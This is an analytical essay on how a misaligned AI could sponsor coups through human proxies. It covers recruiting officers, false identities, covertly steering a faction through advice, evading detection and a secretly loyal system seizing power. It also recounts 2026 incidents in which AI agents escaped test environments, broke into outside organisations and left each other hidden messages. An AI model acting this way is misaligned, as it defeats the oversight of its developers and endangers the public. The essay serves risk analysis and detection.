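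Suppose the Aztec empire had five million people and disease killed nine in ten of them. Cortés's original 500 men would still have faced half a million people, or a thousand for each Spaniard, so deaths alone do not explain his victory. But the empire would also have lost most of its commanders, heirs and tax collectors, and its power to resist may have fallen by far more than nine-tenths. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies too. The disagreement is about how much an empire weakens when its chain of command breaks down. Historians would have to settle that, because population figures don't measure it.

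Kokotajlo's best reply to the objection about disease is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Afonso had superior ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he wanted ports, not whole empires. His case is therefore the least informative of the three about ruling through a local faction.

Kokotajlo also denies that he picked convenient cases, saying that he predicted a third conqueror from the same period and then found Afonso. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that between six and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He did not know how many attempts on India had failed. Lists of famous coups also undercount failures, because people remember the coups that worked.

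A sponsor usually needs disorder, because it relies on local enemies of the government and cannot easily create them. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk points out that Mexico's peoples were hostile to one another and were looking for allies against the strongest local power. This remains true even if the critics are right about smallpox. An AI in a similar position would have to wait for a country to divide, or find one that already had.

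### Who would help an AI knowingly

The first things an AI needed from people might be ordinary, such as renting a building or signing a contract, and the authorities would see a normal business. Some writers on AI risk expect AIs to get this help through deception, threats and payment, but also through sincere offers. In such an offer, the AI would tell people that it was likely to end up in charge and would treat its friends well.

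Some people might side with an AI against other humans because they share its goals or think it would govern better than politicians do. Others might not care about its goals but be devoted to the AI itself, as they might be to a friend or lover. There is evidence of this attachment, such as the protests over GPT-4o, but none of those protesters is known to have taken a serious risk for the model.

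Most of the useful help for an AI attempting a coup would probably come from people with motives other than devotion to it. If one user in a million would knowingly risk prison for an AI, a system with 500 million users would have 500 such people. But a coup needs people who hold commands or offices. If one adult in ten thousand has such a post, there is only about a one in twenty chance that the 500 would include one. Both rates are invented, and the chance might be higher because an AI might reach officers more often than it reaches other people.

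Ambition and local hatreds seem more likely to lead factions to serve an AI. The Tlaxcalans fought alongside the Spanish to defeat the Aztecs, not for the good of Spain. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one participant suggests that a misaligned AI could "divide and rule" by offering greedy people chances to gain power, and so gain influence itself. This could work even with people who dislike AI, if they dislike their rivals more.

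### Few conspirators where it matters

According to Bennett's thesis on sponsored coups, the local risk of a coup limits how many conspirators a sponsor can use. An AI would face the same limit, which may be tightest in the countries that matter most to it. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the full report behind *AI-enabled coups*, told Filan (2025) that mature democracies are pretty robust to military coups. He said American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and strongly expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too. By Singh's reasoning, that expectation would deter even an officer who wanted a coup.

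Officers are easier to recruit in weak states, but these states have few large data centres and little influence over the companies that develop AI. An AI that helped a general take over such a country might gain money and somewhere to operate, but it would still be far from controlling the countries that could shut it down.

Davidson thinks executive coups are more likely. In these, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power one by one, and Davidson cites Venezuela as an example. Powell and Thyne would not count this as a coup because nobody removes the leader. Such a leader is a possible ally for an AI, since he needs no secret plot and can always use advice, surveillance and propaganda. He would probably regard himself as the AI's customer, usually correctly.

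### What an AI's promise is worth

A plotter who knows that his sponsor is an AI has to decide whether to believe it. In the earlier worked example, an officer who stood to gain B = 1 or lose C = 3 joined only if he thought the chance of success was above 75 per cent. Suppose the sponsor promises a further reward R after the coup, and the officer thinks it will keep its word with probability s. His threshold becomes

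C/(B + sR + C)

With R = 3, an officer who trusts the sponsor completely will join if the coup has at least a 43 per cent chance of success. An officer who thinks there is only a one in five chance that the sponsor will pay needs 65 per cent. Only the first would join a coup with a 50 per cent chance of success.

Plotters would probably have little reason to trust an AI sponsor to keep its side of a deal. It has no record of keeping promises to plotters, and no court would enforce the agreement. Its developers might retrain or retire it before it delivered, and the proxy would have no claim on the model that replaced it. The United States often let its proxies down, but they knew it would still exist after the coup.

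The more capable an AI sponsor is, the harder its promise to its proxies might be to believe. After the 1954 coup, the United States needed somebody to govern Guatemala, and that need protected Castillo Armas even when he disappointed his sponsors. In the full report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a coup leader with advanced enough AI could replace all his human supporters, including his closest allies, with AI systems. An AI that had won power could do the same to its proxies, so they would have to trust it to keep its promise once it no longer needed them.

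The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs shows that allies may join a sponsor despite the risk of betrayal. The Spaniards broke the treaties they had signed with local peoples, although the Tlaxcalans enjoyed a favoured status afterwards. The allies knew the Aztecs as an enemy and could see the help the Spaniards offered. It is uncertain whether people would be as willing to gamble on an AI.

There is better evidence on what holds ordinary proxy networks together. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026) note that Iran took four decades to build its network of armed groups abroad, through training, weapons, funding and personal ties. They also cite a study of Indonesian terrorists in which trust in the people who ran operations mattered more than ideology. They think AI could eventually help states build such networks faster by handling communication and planning,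 but that this is unlikely in the near term because cooperation needs lasting relationships that AI cannot yet replace. They have low confidence in the whole idea and know of no case in which AI has enabled groups to cooperate when they previously could not. They were writing about people who use AI to coordinate, and an AI acting for itself would presumably find trust harder to earn.

Some deals need very little trust. Kempkey and colleagues point out that armed groups with different ideologies already trade when an exchange benefits both. An AI could offer a plotter useful information in return for an immediate favour. If the AI provided its side of the deal first, it would bear the risk, as the CIA did in Syria.

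### If the proxies find out, or win

People who discovered that an AI was behind a coup might unite against it. The killing of General Schneider in 1970 united Chile's armed forces behind Allende, and this did not depend on the officers knowing about the CIA's part. An AI might provoke a much wider reaction. Governments have kept quiet about each other's covert wars, but they would have less reason to keep an AI's secrets if it threatened all of them, and its own proxies might fear it as much as their enemies did.

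Whether human factions would serve an AI sponsor is hard to predict. By 1521, people across central Mexico knew who Cortés was and what he had done, yet some cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to remain neutral, and others joined him and later left. A faction in the middle of a fight may fear defeat next week more than an AI next year. It might also refuse to believe warnings about the AI, as most people refused to believe Árbenz when he published the plot against him.

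A ruler who took power with an AI's help would control the police, courts and electricity companies, and might be able to shut the AI down. State sponsors did not face this risk, since a general who took power with Washington's help could cheat the United States but not destroy it. In Peru, the Spaniards ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who turned on them and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. The Spaniards survived because they had soldiers and held the capital. An AI without force of its own would have to rely on hidden copies of itself or on other people's protection.

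Whether the ruler shuts the AI down depends on what he would lose. Suppose the AI's help is worth 2 to him and he values the power he could lose to it at 20. He will keep using it as long as he thinks the chance of betrayal is below 2/20, or 10 per cent. A ruler with many enemies, who could not manage his police or finances without the AI, would tolerate a higher chance. An AI sponsor therefore has a reason to prefer a weak and dependent proxy, much as the CIA liked Castillo Armas because he took advice, but a weak proxy is also less likely to win.

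### Proxies who do not know

Most of these problems get smaller if the proxies never learn that an AI is involved, because they will not fear it or look for a way to shut it off. The incident that AISI reported is some evidence that an AI agent can invent human identities to pressure someone, though the person still refused.

An AI that used a false identity would have to withstand questions. Rashidian needed the BBC's help to convince the Shah that he spoke for Britain, and serious plotters will ask for similar proof, or for a meeting, a passport or a safe house. An AI posing as a foreign government would be believed, as rumours of American marines were in Guatemala, until somebody asked for something that only a government could provide. It could pose as a rich private backer more easily, since nobody would expect it to have embassies. If it hid its help, it would have no more influence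 over the plotters than the CIA had over Frei.

An AI could disguise itself more easily by pretending to be the faction's own tool. The plotters would know they were using an AI but believe it worked for them. They would not ask software for refuge or diplomatic recognition, or wonder whether it would keep its promises, because it would not seem to be making any. The AI would influence them through the plans it drafted and the information it selected. The people with AI advisers whom Kokotajlo describes are in this position, and so perhaps is the ruler who thinks he governs through his machines.

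Steering a faction through advice seems the most plausible way for an AI to have human proxies, but only argument supports this so far. A tool that keeps giving advice against its users' interests will lose their trust, so the AI could steer them only where they could not easily judge the results. A careful faction could also ask a different company's AI to check the plans, though plotters are poorly placed to do this because each outside check could leak the plot.

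### When a human coup becomes the AI's coup

The full report behind *AI-enabled coups* is mainly about people who seize power with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that such a coup could happen whether or not developers align their systems. If the AI is deceptively misaligned, meaning that it only pretends to share its users' goals, the coup might succeed "temporarily", until the AI systems seize power themselves. The authors think people are less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned.

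Filan suggested to Davidson that this danger might deter plotters. Suppose the head of an AI company trains a system to be secretly loyal to him. If the system can hide that loyalty from outsiders, it could also hide its own goals from him. Even if he were 95 per cent sure of its loyalty, there would be a 5 per cent chance that his coup would hand power to the AI, and people who run AI companies already have comfortable lives, so they have a lot to lose.

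Davidson was not convinced, because a company might know that an AI could deceive and still have good reason to think it would not. The company could keep its best tests to itself and train the system to pass only the weaker tests that outsiders use. He also expected secret loyalties to become possible before scheming (an AI hiding its own goals), because a large research effort would be training the system to hide a loyalty, while a scheming AI would have to work out alone how to pass tests it had never seen. He thought that companies willing to release a system commercially would not find it much riskier once they had made it loyal to them.

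Filan answered that a plotter would also have to spread the system more widely and give it more power than he otherwise would. Davidson agreed that this was a good point he had not considered. Worry about misalignment would also stop a company from rushing its AI into the army. He still expected most companies to release their systems widely because they would not be worried enough.

Davidson also told Filan he thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing. A would-be dictator should worry that the same would presumably be true if that tenth were loyal only to themselves.

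Participants in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* disagree about what a successful coup would reveal. One thinks it would be reassuring if the AI systems gave power back to the human leader, because this would suggest that alignment was working. Another asks why misaligned AIs that had found people useful for taking over the United States would stop finding them useful afterwards, since they might keep the leader in place while they gained more power. He adds that a world in which such a coup was possible would probably also have neglected basic precautions against misaligned AI.

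One way to distinguish a leader's coup from an AI's is to ask what would happen if the leader changed his mind halfway. The coup is his if the AI systems would stop when he called it off, however much of the work they do. If they would carry on or pretend to stop, he is their proxy. Kennedy reserved a similar right to change his mind about the 1963 coup in Saigon, though Lodge doubted that he would be able to use it. The test defines the difference, but a leader could not safely run it, because a deceptive AI would have good reason to obey him until it could disobey successfully.

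Preparing the coup can move it across the line. A participant in the same discussion predicts that plotters would probably train AI to hide its loyalties and get past audits, release it without proper safeguards, and carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or having them independently checked. Each of these steps follows fairly directly from the need for secrecy.

### War as an opening

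Factions fighting for survival may accept help they would refuse in peacetime. Kempkey and colleagues look at civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. There were 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. Kempkey and colleagues write about groups that use AI systems in war, but much of their argument also applies to groups that an AI might sponsor.

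They suggest that time pressure may lead the warring parties to adopt AI systems that nobody has properly tested, and that staff shortages may lead them to give these systems access to intelligence and the power to issue commands. A system pursuing its own goals is also difficult to notice or correct in a country at war. Even if outsiders traced the trouble to an AI, perhaps nobody would have the legal authority, physical access and security to inspect it or switch it off. If so, a faction could shelter an AI as the CIA sheltered Zahedi.

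Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and give no probabilities for it. They also supply most of the counter-arguments. Commanders may become more cautious about AI in war, because an unpredictable system can lose a battle. Developers may learn to make AI safe without making it slower or less capable, in which case haste would matter less. Satellite images and AI tools for analysing public information may make war zones easier to watch. All three ways they think war could lead to a loss of control also depend on smaller states and armed groups getting very capable AI.

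An AI sponsor would also have to compete with states. Foreign governments often offer weapons to factions in civil wars, and an AI that could offer only plans and messages would be much less attractive. It would have a better chance with groups that every state had abandoned.

### The pace of officers and crowds

An AI that works through people loses much of its speed advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. But the officers, politicians and crowds on whom a coup depends would still take as long as they do now to meet, hesitate and decide.

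Nobody has measured how much this would cost an AI sponsor, but a simple formula shows how it works. Let t be the time that an operation spends on thinking and planning, h the time that it spends waiting for people, and k the factor by which the AI thinks faster. The operation takes

t/k + h

The operation in Guatemala lasted about ten months. If planning took half of that time, an AI that thought 30 times faster would cut the planning to about five days, but the whole operation would still take more than five months. Thinking 365 times faster would save less than five more days. If planning took only two of the ten months, even an infinitely fast AI would need about eight months.

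An AI could shorten the wait by talking to many people at once, which the CIA's small stations could not do. But each new contact raises the risk of a leak, and an officer the AI has spoken to privately still does not know what the other officers will do. Some delays have nothing to do with the sponsor. The Shah took more than two weeks to agree to sign the decrees, even with emissaries of two governments pressing him.

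Speed would help more once the coup had begun. The CIA's station in Tehran was out of touch with the plotters on the night of the first attempt. An AI that could follow every report and answer within seconds might have noticed sooner which units were wavering, but only if it had people in the right places with working telephones.

A slow operation also gives the proxies more time to talk and the developers more time to notice something odd. In the experiments, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation faded within months. An AI would probably choose this route only while it could plan a takeover but could not replace the people needed to carry it out.

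That period could be short if armies quickly buy robots that can do a soldier's work. But Davidson told Filan that he does not expect one general-purpose model to control every robot and drone directly. Hundreds of specialised AI systems might run different equipment, with military contractors checking the designs and security officers watching for foreign sabotage. Even a very capable AI might be unable to keep secret control over all of that, in which case an ambitious colonel could remain useful to it for years.

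## How an AI sponsor could be found out

The CIA's part in coups came out because officers reported its approaches, soldiers captured its people, and officials talked or opened the files. An AI sponsor would face most of the same risks. Fewer people would need to know about its role, but its developers might have a detailed record of what it did, and they could stop it once they found out.

Nobody has caught an AI sponsoring a coup. The nearest evidence comes from four cases in 2026 in which AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computers without permission. The agents recruited nobody, so the cases are evidence of how long people take to notice an AI acting where it should not and to tell others, but not of how an army officer would react to one.

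### The officer who reports and the courier who is caught

In Syria in 1957, officers whom the CIA had approached told their own intelligence service. An AI would run the same risk with everyone it contacted, as an AI agent did with a software maintainer who refused its code. But the Syrian officers could also name the Americans who had paid them. An officer who had only exchanged messages with a stranger could hand over the messages, and his superiors would probably suspect a foreign government before a machine. They could still arrest the other plotters, so his report might end the plot without exposing the AI, which could then try someone else.

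A local courier who dealt with an AI only by text would be able to reveal less about his sponsor than the American pilot captured in Indonesia, but police could take his phone and trace the accounts on it to the companies that run them.

Investigators made a similar connection in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had kept stolen material in an account on a third company's service. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys in that account and warned Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them because it knew an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also come across the account in its own investigation, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

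### The money trail

The CIA could bring cash into a country and change it on the black market. An AI has to pay through an account, so it must either use one belonging to somebody who can read the statement or open one by passing a company's checks on new customers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its model Mythos 5 ran into such checks during a security test. The model wanted to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, which it took to be part of the exercise. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the address. It tried several ways to get money for the number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider it could use instead, so the checks only delayed it.

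A coup would need larger sums, and a bank would presumably look harder at those. But the purpose of a payment is rarely clear from the payment itself, just as the reason share prices rose before American-backed coups was not clear at the time.

### Five people instead of fifty

In the earlier example, with fifty people in the secret and p = 0.02, the chance of a leak was about 64 per cent. An AI would not need a station full of officers. If only five people know, the chance is

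1 − 0.98^5

or about 10 per cent. A small group can also keep a secret for longer. If each person has a 0.4 per cent chance of leaking in any month, five people run the same risk in ten months as fifty people run in one, about 18 per cent.

The formula covers only people who might reveal a secret they share. An AI that worked only through unwitting proxies could bring the number of people who know the secret down to zero, and the formula would then wrongly give no risk of exposure. Investigators could still read the traces that the operation left in machines. As far as is publicly known, no human was in on the attack on Hugging Face, yet the two companies worked out what had happened within about ten days.

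Suppose that somebody finds these traces and understands them with probability r, whatever the people do. The chance of exposure becomes

1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)^n

With five people and p = 0.02, an r of 0.3 raises the chance of discovery from 10 to 37 per cent. At an r of 0.6 it reaches 64 per cent, and the advantage of having only five people in the secret is gone. Nobody knows what r would be, but it is probably lower for an AI that mostly talks to people than for one that breaks into computers, because a conversation with a colonel looks much like the ordinary conversations around it.

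An insider who had no part in an AI's plan may also expose it. A CIA officer who learned about a coup had a duty to keep it secret, but an engineer who notices that his company's AI is writing to colonels has no such duty to the AI, although he may worry about his employer or his job.

### The written record

The CIA could throw out its own files on Iran, but an AI that runs on its developer's computers would not normally decide which records to keep. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July 2026 and had found all three of its break-ins by the next day.

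The records also contained the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, which was more direct evidence than anything available to the senators who investigated the Chilean plots of 1970. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was a simulation.

Logs help only if the developer holds them and somebody reads them with the right question in mind.

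### Who noticed the four break-ins

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company's own detection software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but not which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

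Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents misusing its internal network, and the matching passwords turned up on 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts OpenAI's confirmation roughly ten days after the intrusion. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with the alert in OpenAI's report. In either account, the victim knew about the attack several days before the company running the agents did.

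Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in November that his team had seen many simultaneous attack attempts, some of them clumsy. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the team quickly realized from this that it was not facing an ordinary human attacker. An AI that contacted many officers at once might give itself away in the same way if the officers told each other about it.

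The Australian case took much longer to come out. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and texts tabled in parliament. They show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of old runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A tip from a worried officer might not reach the government any faster.

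Anthropic's three break-ins began in April. On 27 July it told Irregular, which had helped run the tests, and contacted the affected organisations. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test that was also run by Irregular. In one case, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, it guessed passwords until one worked. Irregular told Google in late July. Google says it informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but it confirmed the break-ins publicly only when The Wall Street Journal asked. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the break-ins worth disclosing because they did no harm and the model stopped once it identified the companies as real.

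| Event (2026) | Discovery | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From April: Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | Anthropic, 23–24 July, from its own records | Victims from 27 July, public on 30 July |
| May: Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Public in September, after a newspaper's questions |
| 19 June: an OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, by 12 August, from its own records | Agency on 10 September, public later that month |
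| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |

The other three cases became known only after Hugging Face went public. Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, much as the published memos about ITT led to the inquiries into Chile.

The table is certainly incomplete. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It had made 27 of these cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. The table's delays also come only from break-ins that somebody found, so they probably understate the usual delay.

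### Acting on a warning

OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal file server since May. The server failed on 4 July, and the staff who repaired it noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. By 6 July they had rebuilt the server and closed one of the gaps the agents had used, but on 8 July agents reached the internet through the server again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the California complaint both emphasize such signs. Árbenz also knew in 1954 that a coup was coming, but he could not stop it because he lacked reliable officers. OpenAI was in a better position to act because it owned the machines.

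OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It blocked the security test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. Anthropic stopped its cyber security tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It later halted some training too, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary in a public register of AI incidents.

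Unlike the CIA, an AI sponsor could be switched off, but that would not stop its proxies. Viaux's men went ahead in Chile after the CIA told them to wait, and officers already committed to a coup might do the same if their AI adviser went silent.

The authorities had more trouble deciding what to do. According to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police but chose not to sue. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the agent does not seem to have broken any existing law.

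California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information. In a reply quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published its findings and notified the organisations affected. No court has yet tested the allegations.

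### Duties to report

Australian law let companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. Companies would have to report incidents within a fixed time, and a new regulator could test their models and penalise the companies. Those that reported promptly could expect some protection from penalties. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI from doing serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. None of these measures was law at the beginning of December.

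The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI then took another 29 to tell the agency. A reporting deadline that starts when the company finds out could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first takes better monitoring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian parliament that an alarm now sounds if a model in testing uses the internet unexpectedly, and that this let the company report a later break-in to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

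Detection also depends on what a company has to report. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the Australian government's announcement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define a model that is out of control. Google's reasons for staying silent about Gemini would be a defence under some definitions but not others. A duty to report may also do little when legislators are not paying attention, as with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment on covert action.

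### Checks, whistleblowers and outside evaluators

Companies that host accounts and payments can detect an AI sponsor without knowing anything about coups. PyPI's automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but 15 real computers had already run it. A forged letter or an invented general could mislead officers just as quickly, and deleting the rumour would not make them forget it.

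Whistleblower channels would help an engineer who notices something odd to report it. If a safe channel raised each person's chance of speaking up from 2 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of five people did so would rise from 10 to 41 per cent. In Syria, the officers knew they could go to Sarraj. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged its employees from speaking up about safety, which, if true, would have made such reports less likely.

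Outside evaluators are people from other organisations who test a company's models or watch how it tests them. In October, an Australian parliamentary committee proposed that the government place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), published by a small news site, reports that OpenAI announced on the day California sued that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. The American government has testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, but it removed the details from its website within a week of announcing them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

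Outside evaluators can also make mistakes. Claude and Gemini reached the internet from Irregular's test environments, although Irregular itself told Google. Evaluators also see only what the company agrees to show them. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the server failure of 4 July.
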